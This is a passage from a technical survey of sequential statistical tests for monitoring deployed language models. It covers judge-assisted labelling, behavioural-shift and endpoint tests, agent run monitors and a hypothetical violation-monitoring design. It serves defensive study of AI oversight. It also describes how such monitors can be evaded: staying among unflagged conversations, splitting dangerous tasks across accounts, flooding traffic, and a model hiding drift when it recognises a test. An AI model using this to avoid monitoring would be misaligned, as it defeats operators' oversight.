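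These savings are modest. On the noisy images, the separate judge cut the delay between the risk passing the limit and the alarm from 200 steps to 160, and saved 40 of 800 labels. On the language-model task, GPT-4.1 cut the delay from 250 steps to 170 and saved 80 of 530 labels. With 16 cases per step, an alarm 80 steps earlier also means 1,280 fewer users get a model whose risk is too high. The judge had to score about 7,200 deployment cases before the alarm, or 90 for every label saved. This is worthwhile if human labels cost much more than judge calls.

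A stronger judge than GPT-4.1 would probably save more labels, but finding one gets harder as the deployed model improves. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) cites a result by Dorner and colleagues that such a correction saves at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

### Betting with a judge

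The correction also works for tests that bet directly against a limit. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply it to the multiplier of the bettor's wealth. Every case has a known probability π of getting a true label. Without a label, the bettor uses the multiplier for the judged loss. With one, the multiplier becomes

judged multiplier + (true multiplier − judged multiplier) / π.

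If π is 10%, the correction applies to a tenth of cases and is multiplied by ten in each. The average is therefore the same as with full labelling, and the false alarm guarantee still holds. Like other direct bets, this tests whether the risk stays within the limit at every step. The same substitution lets other e-processes work with few labels, provided their multipliers have known positive bounds.

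Wealth must never become negative, which limits the size of the bets. If multipliers range from a to b, the worst case is when the judge's label gives b and the true label gives a, so the share of cases labelled, π, must be at least 1 − a/b. With the bet used earlier to detect a rise in the error rate to 10% when the limit is 5%, an error doubles wealth and a correct output multiplies it by 0.947. This bet would require labels for at least 53% of cases. If the operator labels only 0.5% of cases, the bet size λ can't exceed about 0.005, compared with 1.05 under full labelling.

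Small bets still add up, because the bettor now bets on every case. At a true risk of 10%, the growth-rate approximation gives the following waits for an alarm at a wealth of 20:

| Method, with 0.5% of cases labelled | Cases | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 29,000 | 145 |
| Judge's flags counted as losses of 1 | 42,000 | 210 |
| Judge's flags converted to probabilities | 25,000 | 125 |
| Perfect judge | 12,000 | 60 |

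The middle rows use the same judge as before, which flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Only 64% of the answers it flags are wrong, so treating each flag as a certain error leads to large corrections whenever a label contradicts it. An operator can estimate the 64% from earlier labels. With a limit of 9%, the same conversion reduces the number of labels from about 5,100 to 2,800, so here too the judge helps most with small rises.

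Csillag and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts forest types from map and satellite data. They labelled about 0.5% of cases and trained a second model to predict the first model's errors, updating it after every label. To simulate a harmful shift, they replaced a growing share of the true labels with wrong ones. The prediction-powered test raised its alarm much earlier than a test that used only the labelled cases. A test that simply filled in missing labels with predictions raised a false alarm before the risk had passed the limit. Without a shift, no method raised an alarm.

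The inputs kept the same distribution throughout, so no label-free test could have detected this shift. But the shift was extreme, with every label replaced by the middle of the stream, so the large advantage may not carry over to a rise of a few points.

### Choosing which cases to label

So far, every case has had the same chance of getting a label. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give a higher chance to cases on which the judge is uncertain. They divide each correction by that case's own labelling probability, so the estimate stays unbiased. A case adds

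(true loss − judged loss)² × (1/π − 1)

to the variance, which is zero when the judge is right. Labels are therefore most useful where the judge is likely to be wrong, and Zrnic and Candès set π in proportion to the expected size of the judge's error.

In the running example, the judge's verdict leaves much more uncertainty about flagged answers, 64% of which are wrong, than about unflagged ones, 2.3% of which are wrong. If 1% of all answers were labelled, the rule would label about 2.5% of the flagged answers and 0.8% of the others. For a precision that requires 100 labels without the judge, uniform labelling with the judge would require 54, and this rule would require 40. In Zrnic and Candès's own experiments, the largest saving was at least 80% of the labels that classical methods required.

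Those savings are for estimates with a fixed labelling budget. A sequential test keeps its false alarm guarantee under these conditions:

- **Known probabilities.** The operator sets each case's labelling probability before seeing its label, using only past data, the input and the judge's score. A random draw then decides.
- **No unchecked overestimates.** Every case whose true loss could be below the judged loss has a positive chance of getting a label.
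- **Safe bets.** The bets are small enough that no possible label can make wealth negative.

Zhou and colleagues show that cases with the lowest possible judged loss can safely go unlabeled, because the judge can only understate their harm. But a test that does this would miss every error that the judge misses, which is a serious weakness when the errors are rare safety violations.

A very confident judge can be a problem because of the limit on bets. Suppose the judge gives some answers a 99% chance of being wrong, and the rule labels only one in 10,000 of them. If a labeled answer turned out to be right, the correction would subtract about 9,900 times λ from the multiplier. So λ must stay below about 0.0001 for every case, even if the judge never makes this mistake.

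Zhou and colleagues compare two versions of a language model on a fixed pool of prompts. The probability that their rule labels a prompt is at least proportional to how far the true outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. In their simulations, this rule needed fewer labels as the judge improved, but the rule that minimises variance needed more as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

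Active labelling also depends on how well the judge's uncertainty scores predict its errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor scores can make the estimates noisy and the intervals wide. Ma and Candès address this problem in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) by learning a smoother labelling rule from the data. A simpler precaution, which Zhou and colleagues also use, is to choose some of the cases for labelling uniformly at random.

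It isn't clear how much active labelling adds in a sequential test. In the forest experiment, the alarm came only slightly earlier with active labelling, which also used slightly more labels. According to an analysis cited in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), uniform labelling may do about as well for intervals that are valid at all times. Newer methods still combine the two ideas. For example, *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses several judges and chooses human labels adaptively within a long-run budget.

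The evidence collected so far can also guide the labelling, as in the rules that Cao studied. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) raises the labelling probability from a low floor towards 1 as the bettor's wealth approaches the alarm threshold. A cheap judge scored every output, and a strong judge supplied the labels, which were assumed to be true. In a simulated drop in quality confined to one topic, this rule cost 21% to 28% as much as having the strong judge score everything. A rule triggered by the cheap judge's scores cost 87% to 89% as much, because the drop didn't show up in those scores. But Li's rule was slower to raise an alarm, and on the faintest drops it did no better than a fixed labelling rate with the same budget.

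## What has been tested on language models so far?

Researchers have run several tests with false alarm guarantees on language models, but most have a different null hypothesis from a test for harmful shift. Some detect a change in the model, and others a failure in a single answer or task. The question-answering experiment with a judge, described above, comes closest because it compared the running risk with a tolerance. However, its questions came from benchmarks, and its loss counted wrong answers, not unsafe ones.

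### Has the model's behaviour changed?

Developers often keep training a language model after assessing it, and even training on a narrow task can change unrelated behaviour. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test for such changes. A company could use the test while fine-tuning its own model, and a regulator could use it to check a certified model through an API.

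The test sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one. A scoring function gives every answer a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions of scores is at most a tolerance ε. Each prompt multiplies the bettor's wealth by

(1 + φ(original score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε,

where φ is a small neural network whose outputs stay between −1/2 and 1/2. The network trains only on earlier batches, and the alarm comes when wealth reaches 1/α.

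The distance is the largest average difference between φ(original score) and φ(current score) that any permitted network can produce. Under the null hypothesis, this distance is at most ε, so the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The false alarm guarantee then follows from Ville's inequality.

Here the model may change while the distribution of prompts stays fixed, which is the reverse of the usual shift problem. An operator could run the test on live traffic by sending every prompt to both models, but the test still wouldn't detect a harmful shift in the prompts. If users began sending more dangerous prompts to an unchanged model, both sets of scores would rise together.

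In their first experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. They tested for changes in toxicity, with the tolerance set to zero and the false alarm rate to 5%. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When both sets of answers came from the same original model, false alarms stayed below 5%.

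They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, and its average toxicity rose. One version, trained on tasks that included detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. At low tolerances, the test detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. It detected a version less often as the tolerance approached that version's estimated distance from the original. For one version, 3 of 24 runs ended in a false alarm at two of the tolerances. If the true false alarm rate were 5%, three or more false alarms in 24 runs would occur about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence against the guarantee.

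### A tolerance for change is not a tolerance for harm

The distance in this test doesn't distinguish improvements from declines, so an improvement can also raise an alarm. Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages. Aya-23-8B scored 0.297 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and Llama 3 scored 0.168. They set the tolerance to the distance that adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompts would cause. As they had expected, the test raised an alarm in nearly all 32 runs after only 100 prompts. These would be false alarms for an operator who cared only about worse translations.

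The tolerance is also hard to interpret. If every score is 0 or 1, the distance is roughly the change in the rate of 1s. For graded scores, the distance has no such simple meaning and depends on the network. In one check on toxicity, the estimated distance kept growing with the amount of training data until the prompts ran out.

A positive tolerance reduces the test's power more than the paper's theory implies. Richter and colleagues state that some permitted network can make wealth grow in the long run whenever the distance exceeds ε, but this is true in general only when ε is zero. Suppose the share of toxic answers rises from 2% to 5%, the two models' toxic answers occur independently, and ε is 0.01. The distance is almost 0.03, so the null hypothesis is false. The best network makes typical wealth grow by 0.7% per prompt before the division by e^ε. The division removes 1%, so typical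 wealth shrinks by about 0.3% per prompt, and more data won't help. Wealth tends to grow only if the toxic share exceeds about 5.8%. Subtracting the tolerance inside the bet would avoid this problem, and the test would then detect the rise to 5% after about 970 prompts. The false alarm guarantee holds with either method.

Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. If the test raises no alarm, that result therefore covers only behaviour that the chosen prompts bring out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that, when it finds no drift, also gives the size of drift that could remain hidden. This method can also miss drift if the model recognises the test and hides the change.

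That method uses the same judge before and after a change to cancel the judge's biases, but they cancel only partly if the judge misses some failures. The judge in the earlier example flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the share of flagged answers rises from 12.5% to 20%, which understates the increase by a quarter. If the new model's errors are also harder to recognise, the judge could miss the increase altogether.

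### Are two endpoints serving the same model?

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a stricter null hypothesis, which allows no difference between distributions. It covers the case where a user pays a company to run an open model but can't see whether the company has altered it, for example by quantizing it (storing its weights with less precision) to save money. The user collects answers to the same prompts from the company's endpoint and from a trusted copy, then tests whether the two distributions of answers are equal.

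The best statistic in "Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" is a version of maximum mean discrepancy that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. The test raises an alarm if answers from different endpoints match less often than answers from the same endpoint. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking at a false alarm rate of 5%. The test has a fixed sample size, so a user who runs it every day needs to correct for repeated testing.

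In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. They accepted either full or half precision as the reference, so a switch between the two, which they considered harmless, did not count as a difference. Other harmless changes could still raise an alarm. On a coding benchmark, differences in accuracy explained only about 39% of the variation in the distance between endpoints' outputs, and some pairs had very different outputs but similar accuracy.

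A later paper, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), describes a much cheaper way to detect changes, which requests a single token and compares the probabilities the endpoint reports for it. On a benchmark of small model changes, this method separated changed from unchanged models better than model equality testing did, and it cut the estimated yearly cost from $146 to $0.14. The researchers also checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They didn't know when the models had changed, so they used a rule of thumb for alarms whose criteria included a rise of at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean.

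*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that a model's parameters haven't changed. An operator who updates a model on purpose already knows this is false. Tests like this can reveal undisclosed changes, but they don't measure whether a change did any harm. A result of "no difference" also applies only to the prompts tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to three unofficial providers, warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a provider serves the promised model.

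### Is this run going to fail?

Other tests monitor one task at a time. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are language models that carry out a task in a series of steps, such as searches or calculations. After each step, a second model called a verifier scores the work so far. Their null hypothesis is that the current run will end in a correct result.

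E-valuator needs a set of past runs with known outcomes, which it splits into two parts. It uses the first part to train a classifier for each step, which estimates the probability of success from all the scores so far. It then calculates

evidence of failure = (probability of failure / probability of success) × (share of successful runs / share of failed runs).

For example, suppose 60% of past runs succeeded, and the classifier now gives the current run a 20% chance of success. The evidence is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. If the probabilities were exact, this would be the likelihood ratio from Wald's test, and an alarm at 1/α would keep the false alarm rate at or below α. Because they are estimates, E-valuator sets the threshold from the second part of the data. It records the highest evidence reached in each successful run and chooses a threshold that few such runs would exceed. With the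 settings in the paper and a false alarm rate of 5%, setting the threshold alone requires at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the monitor never raises an alarm.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and general questions. The table shows the results at a permitted false alarm rate of 40% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

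| Monitor | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Evidence with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 0.12 | 0.36 |

A 40% limit would be far too high for most services because it lets the monitor interrupt up to two in five good runs. The number of tokens saved by stopping bad runs early also varied. On the MATH dataset, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy. On its best dataset, E-valuator kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens. All six datasets measure correctness, and Sadhuka and colleagues mention harmful runs only as a future application.

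### Does a simple threshold work as well?

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares E-valuator with a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold, which is set using past safe runs. One version controls the false alarm rate on average over possible sets of such runs. For example, with 199 safe runs and a permitted rate of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 5%. A stricter version uses an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate.

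They used three kinds of data:

- **Mathematics.** Claude Haiku 4.5 and a much weaker Mistral model solved problems from MATH, and a specialised verifier scored each step.
- **Red teaming.** In conversations published in 2022, people tried to make a language model behave badly. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scored the conversation after each turn.
- **FineHarm.** A small model trained on this dataset judged harmful answers token by token.

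The simple thresholds kept false alarms within their limits. E-valuator did too with a calibrated threshold, but the version with a threshold of 1/α exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on the Mistral model. The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of monitor. Power was close to 1 on FineHarm but stayed below 0.8 on the red-teaming data. On the Mistral model's solutions to maths problems, with a false alarm rate near 30%, monitors detected more than 90% of wrong solutions when they used the specialised verifier and about half when they used only the model's own token probabilities.

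Schirmer and colleagues also report that the simple thresholds raised alarms earlier on MATH, after about half of a wrong solution. However, they averaged the delay only over the failures that each monitor detected. Suppose one monitor catches 60 failures halfway through the run, and a second catches the same 60 at the same point plus 20 more at the very end. The second monitor is better, but its average delay is 62.5% of the run instead of 50%. This could explain part of the difference on MATH, where E-valuator detected more failures, but not the result on FineHarm, where the simple thresholds detected more failures and did so earlier.

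An alarm halfway through an answer may also come after the harm. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) proposes measuring alarms from the token at which a failure begins. For example, an alarm 50% of the way through an answer is a warning if the harmful part starts at 80%, but is too late to prevent any of the harmful part if it runs from 10% to 40%.

Both methods can limit missed failures instead of false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues did this with their thresholds. Sadhuka and colleagues explain that E-valuator can do it too if one swaps the two hypotheses, although Schirmer and colleagues write that it can't. Neither method protects against distribution shift, because their guarantees assume that past and new runs come from the same distribution. A new kind of user could therefore raise the false alarm rate without any change in safety.

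### From single runs to the whole stream

An alarm on one run doesn't show that the model's risk has risen. Suppose a model has always failed in 2% of runs, and a monitor flags 80% of failing runs and 5% of successful ones. The monitor will flag 6.5% of all runs, or 65,000 out of a million runs a day. About 49,000 of those alarms are false, which is consistent with the guarantee because it covers each run separately. The other 16,000 are correct, but they reflect a risk that the operator already knew about and may have accepted.

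A test of a stream of runs has to treat each run as one observation and test the share of runs that fail. Multiplying the evidence from successive runs wouldn't work, because the product tests whether *every* run succeeds, and we already know this is false for any model that sometimes fails.

One option is to use the run-level flags as losses. In the example, a risk of 2% corresponds to 6.5% of runs flagged, so a bettor can bet that the flagged share exceeds 6.5%. If the risk rises to 5%, the growth-rate approximation gives an alarm after about 790 runs, compared with 184 if every run had a true label. But this works only as long as the monitor's own error rates stay the same:

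| | Failing runs | Successful runs flagged | All runs flagged | Flagged runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 2% | 5% | 6.5% | 25% |
| Harmful shift | 5% | 5% | 8.75% | 46% |
| Benign shift | 2% | 7.5% | 8.95% | 18% |

The benign shift raises the flagged share slightly more than the harmful one does. True labels for a random sample of flagged and unflagged runs would distinguish the two cases, as in the tests that correct a judge. The operator would have to let some flagged runs finish to learn which of them succeed.

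### Proposals for monitoring deployed models

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, June 2026) proposes monitoring a model's stream of interactions. Each completed interaction would be scored for a property such as calibration, safety or refusal behaviour, and a sequential test would raise an alarm when the scores moved away from their reference behaviour. The operator could then recalibrate the system, ask people to review it or suspend a feature. The paper is a discussion article with no experiments.

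Xie points out that interactions with a language model are rarely independent. Users adapt their prompts to earlier answers, and the documents and tools the model relies on also change. An alarm threshold that assumes independence may therefore allow too many false alarms. Direct bets against a fixed limit, described earlier, avoid this problem.

The proposal is to detect change, so someone would still have to interpret an alarm. Suppose 5% of prompts are dangerous, and a model refuses 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones, or about 6.4% of all prompts. If dangerous prompts double to 10%, the refusal rate rises to 10.8%, and dangerous prompts that get an answer double from 0.5% to 1% of all prompts. The refusal rate would rise just as much if the model instead began to refuse 6.6% of harmless prompts, but dangerous prompts that get an answer would stay at 0.5% of all prompts. An alarm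 on the refusal rate can't distinguish between these cases.

Other proposals for deployed models also measure change. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests storing a model's original response distributions and measuring how far later responses differ from them. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) presents a drift detector for agents in commercial use, but its drift test set is 100 prompts written by hand.

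A limited search of arXiv found no test run on real deployment traffic that compares a safety risk with a tolerance. Such tests may still exist, since the search didn't cover AI companies' own publications, and companies could run them without publishing the results.

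## How could such a test be built for a safety property of a deployed language model?

An operator could combine the methods described so far into a test of one safety property, the share of conversations in which a language model gives prohibited help, such as instructions for making a weapon. The design below is hypothetical, and no one has reported testing it. Its false alarm guarantee follows from the mathematics, but its detection times are calculated for an invented service with one million conversations a day, of which reviewers can label 400.

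### What counts as a violation

The test evaluates whole conversations, because a user can spread a dangerous request over several harmless-looking messages and a test of single answers could miss it. Xie argues that the record should also include the documents the model retrieved, the outputs of its tools and the user's feedback. The operator needs a rule for when a conversation ends, such as 24 hours without a message.

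The loss is 1 if any answer in the conversation gives help that a written policy prohibits, and 0 otherwise. A graded loss with an upper limit would also work. For example, a vague answer could count as 0.1 and a usable recipe as 1.

Trained reviewers supply the true labels. Violations are so rare that even occasional reviewer mistakes matter. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a violation and reviewers wrongly report a violation in 1 of every 10,000 clean conversations, the measured share is about double the true share. A second and a third reviewer should therefore check every reported violation, which takes little work because there are few reports. Missed violations are harder to correct. If reviewers miss 20% of violations, the true share can reach 1.25 in 10,000 before the measured share passes 1 in 10,000.

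The lack of good labels is a common problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists missing ground truth among the main barriers to checking whether a deployed system still works as intended. The paper summarises three workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a review of 87 papers.

### Why a fixed ceiling suits this property

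The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas normally compares the target risk with the source risk plus a tolerance. For a language model, the source would be the safety assessment, whose prompts are usually chosen to be hard. Suppose every assessment prompt asks for prohibited help, and the model complies with 2% of them. In deployment, perhaps 0.5% of conversations contain such a request. If the model complies with 2% of those too, the violation rate is 0.5% × 2%, or 1 in 10,000 conversations. A tolerance of one percentage point above the source risk would set the alarm threshold at 3%, which is 300 times the violation rate in deployment.

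Small assessment sets make the alarm line even less useful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. Even if these requests were a random sample of traffic and a model refused all 313, the 97.5% upper bound on its violation rate would be 1.2%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 36,900 randomly sampled conversations without a violation.

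The assessed rate also depends heavily on how queries are worded. The same paper found that rewriting a query, without intending to attack the model, can change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. The violation rate could therefore rise because people phrase their requests differently, even if neither the model nor the topics changed. The paper also found that repeated sampling produced a harmful output for many more queries than a single answer would suggest.

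A fixed ceiling avoids these problems because it doesn't use the assessment. Here the ceiling is 1 in 10,000, or 100 violations a day, but someone has to justify that number. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe wanted guidance on which baselines and thresholds should trigger a review.

A large deterioration can also go undetected under a ceiling. If the true share starts at 1 in 100,000, it can rise almost tenfold before an alarm is due. To detect such a rise, an operator could label a random sample of early deployment traffic and run a second test that raises an alarm when the share in later deployment traffic exceeds the share in that sample by more than a set tolerance.

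A test that waits for violations to accumulate is the wrong safeguard when a single violation could cause a catastrophe, because even a small share of violations is then unacceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and mitigates catastrophic and systemic risks from its deployed models.

### The cost of rarity

Suppose first that reviewers label randomly chosen conversations. The table shows roughly how many labels the test needs for its wealth to grow from 1 to 20, using the best bet and the growth-rate approximation from earlier sections.

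| Ceiling | Share rises to twice the ceiling | Share rises to ten times the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,700 | 210 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 77,500 | 2,100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 7.8 million | 214,000 |

The evidence comes almost entirely from the violations that reviewers find. If the share doubles, the alarm comes after they find about 16 violations, whatever the ceiling, and if it rises tenfold, after about two. Reviewers need the rest of the labels mainly to find those few cases.

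At 400 labels a day, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 harmful outputs in 10,000 would take 194 days. With a ceiling of 1 in a million, detecting a doubling would take 53 years. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that even at a rate of 1 in a million, a service with a million queries a day would produce about one harmful output daily.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged conversations

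A judge can find most of the violations while flagging only a small share of conversations. Suppose it flags 1% of traffic and catches 90% of violations. Of the day's million conversations, it flags 10,000, including 90 of the 100 violations. Violations therefore make up about 0.9% of flagged conversations, compared with 0.01% of all conversations.

The operator could label only flagged conversations and test whether more than 0.9% of them are violations. If that share doubled to 1.8%, the test would need only about 850 labels to detect it. But if twice as many people start asking for prohibited help, the judge flags 20,000 conversations, of which 180 are violations. The number of violations has doubled, but their share among flagged conversations is still 0.9%, so the test doesn't detect the increase. It also misses new kinds of violations that the judge doesn't recognise.

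To cover both cases, the operator can sample both groups with known probabilities and weight the results. For each label, a coin toss decides whether to draw from the flagged or the unflagged conversations. Each violation found then counts as

weight = group's share of the day's traffic / group's share of the draws.

A flagged violation has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, an unflagged one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and a clean conversation counts as 0. The average weighted loss equals the true share of violations in the day's traffic, however accurate the judge is. If the judge flags twice as many conversations, the weight of a flagged violation doubles to 0.04, so the test now detects the increase after about 4,400 labels.

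Auditors already use unequal sampling of this kind. *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021) describes a financial audit that draws items with probability proportional to their recorded value. An operator could instead test the two groups separately and combine the evidence, as *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) does with groups of ballots. The operator would then have to consider every way of dividing the permitted errors between the groups, whereas the weighted loss needs only one test. The operator could also use the judge's scores in the estimate itself, through the prediction-powered correction described earlier, but here the scores only determine how likely a conversation is to get a label.

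The operator still has to decide how to divide the labels. In the table below, the share of violations doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 in two ways. In the first, the judge still catches 90% of them. In the second, its catch rate halves to 45%, so the entire increase is in unflagged violations. Each figure assumes the best bet for that case.

| Share of labels for flagged conversations | Weight of an unflagged violation | Labels if the judge still catches 90% | Labels if its catch rate halves |
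|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (random sampling) | 1 | 77,500 | 77,500 |
| 9% | 1.1 | 10,800 | 36,700 |
| 50% | 2 | 2,200 | 42,900 |
| 91% | 11 | 1,300 | 206,000 |
| 100% | – | 1,150 | usually no alarm |

An even split works well in both cases. Because half of the labels go to unflagged conversations, the test never needs more than about twice as many labels as random sampling would, even if the judge misses every violation. If only 9% of labels went to unflagged conversations, that limit would rise to 11 times as many. The largest weight therefore shows the worst-case increase in labels from relying on the judge.

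Large weights don't limit the size of the bets in this test. The multiplier, 1 + λ(weighted loss − ceiling), is lowest when the loss is 0, so λ can be anything up to 10,000. The limit is much tighter in the reverse test, which is used to prove safety and in which a violation reduces wealth. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) study that test in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*. A violation with a large weight could make wealth negative, so the lowest labelling probability caps the bet.

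### The test step by step

The complete test uses the even split and a lifetime false alarm rate of 5%:

1. **Close the log.** At the end of each day, the judge scores every conversation that finished that day. The operator stores the flags before drawing the sample.
2. **Draw the sample.** A random number generator makes 400 draws, each with an equal chance of coming from either group. Drawing the same conversation twice is allowed.
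3. **Label.** Reviewers read the drawn conversations without knowing which ones the judge flagged, and other reviewers confirm any violation.
4. **Bet.** For each draw, every bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(weighted loss − 0.0001).
5. **Add new bettors.** Three new bettors enter every day, with λ at 3, 40 and 400. They suit a doubling that the judge mostly misses, a doubling that it mostly catches and a tenfold rise that it mostly catches. On day j they share a starting wealth of 1/(j(j + 1)).
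6. **Raise the alarm** when the total wealth of all the bettors reaches 20.

The null hypothesis is that, on every day, at most 1 in 10,000 logged conversations is a violation. Here the risk is the average loss over the day's logged conversations. The log is fixed before sampling starts, so the only randomness comes from the draws, which the operator controls. Under the null hypothesis, the expected multiplier of every draw is at most 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

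The ceiling should be well above the normal share of violations. If violations average 100 a day, many days will exceed 100 by chance, and the null hypothesis will be false on those days even though nothing has changed.

Daily entry limits the effect of the wealth that bettors lose during a clean period. That loss would be large here, since the bettor with a λ of 40 loses about two thirds of its wealth each day if the true share is half the ceiling. Suppose the share doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 on day 100, and the judge still detects 90% of violations. The growth-rate approximation gives an alarm after about 25 days, compared with under six for a single bettor who starts that day with a wealth of 1 and the best λ. A tenfold rise would be detected after about 220 labels, less than a day's worth. A doubling that the judge mostly misses would take more than a year to detect. If the operator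 accepted an average run length of 1,000 days in place of the lifetime guarantee, the 25-day delay would fall to about 15 days.

A single label can decide whether the test raises an alarm. With a λ of 40, an unflagged violation multiplies wealth by about 80, because it represents thousands of conversations that nobody read. The false alarm guarantee still holds as long as the labels are right, but such a large effect is another reason to check every reported violation carefully.

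The operator also has to write down in advance what happens after an alarm. Participants in the workshops said it was often unclear what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly. The operator could first label another 1,000 recent conversations to find out which topics, accounts and model versions the violations come from. Schirmer and colleagues similarly suggest targeted safety checks after an alarm. Meanwhile, the operator could lower the score at which a safety classifier blocks an answer, and suspend any feature the violations come from. After the repair, the operator should keep adding new bettors on the same schedule instead of restarting the test.

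### Repeated users and attackers who adapt

Conversations on a real service aren't independent. A user who has found a way around the model's safeguards will probably return. The expected loss for that user's next conversation might be 50%, so a null hypothesis about each conversation's expected loss given the past would be false almost immediately, even if the overall share of violations was tiny. The log-based test avoids this problem. Each draw has the same chance of finding a violation whether the day's 100 violations come from 100 people or from one, so the false alarm guarantee still holds.

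One persistent user could still push the share above the ceiling and cause a correct alarm, in which case banning that account might be enough. An operator who cares more about how many people receive prohibited help could count each user's whole day as one unit.

The false alarm guarantee also holds against attackers who learn from earlier attempts. Each day's log may depend on anything that happened before, including previous alarms, because the random draws come after it. But an attacker can make detection slower by working out what the judge flags and staying among the unflagged conversations, where a doubling takes far longer to detect. The operator should therefore keep the judge's rules secret, even though every logged conversation has a positive chance of being labeled and the attacker can't avoid the sample altogether.

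Because the risk is defined as the share of conversations that are violations, attackers can also lower it by flooding the service with harmless conversations. Adding a million to the usual million a day would halve the share without changing the number of violations. The operator can prevent this by setting the ceiling as a number, such as 100 violations a day, and multiplying every weight by the day's traffic divided by one million. This also keeps a rise in ordinary traffic from hiding a rise in violations.

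A more serious weakness is that an attacker can divide one dangerous task among several conversations or accounts, so that none of them counts as a violation on its own. The guarantee still holds for the loss as defined, but the loss no longer measures the harm it was meant to measure. Reviewers would need to see the related conversations together, which is possible only if the operator can link them.

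### When the judge or the traffic changes

The judge will make different errors when the inputs change, for example when users switch to a language it handles badly. The weights depend only on the judge's flags and the sampling probabilities, not on its accuracy, so the estimate stays unbiased and the false alarm guarantee still holds. But detection can take longer. As the earlier table shows, an even split needs nearly 20 times as many labels to detect a doubling if the judge's catch rate halves.

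The operator can move more of the labeling to unflagged conversations when reviewers begin to find violations there. The guarantee still holds if the new split between flagged and unflagged conversations depends only on data from earlier days. The labels also give a running but very imprecise estimate of the catch rate. At the ceiling, only about 1 in 100,000 unflagged conversations is a violation, so reviewers who label 200 of them a day would find one about every 500 days.

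A surge of harmless prompts that look dangerous is easier to handle. Suppose a popular crime novel leads many people to ask about poisons, and the judge's flags rise from 1% to 5% of traffic. If the model still gives prohibited help in 100 conversations a day, violations fall from 0.9% to 0.18% of flagged conversations. The weight of each one rises from 0.02 to 0.10, so the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000 and this test keeps its guarantee.

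The surge does reduce power, because most of the flagged conversations that reviewers label are now harmless. Detecting a doubling would take about 10,400 labels instead of 2,200. Attackers could cause such a surge to gain time. The operator could limit the loss of power by dividing the flagged conversations further, for instance by the judge's score, and sampling the highest-scoring ones more often.

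A surge of truly dangerous prompts can justify an alarm even if the model itself hasn't changed. If twice as many people ask for prohibited help and the model complies at the same rate, violations double, because they depend on both what users ask and how the model responds.

### Model updates

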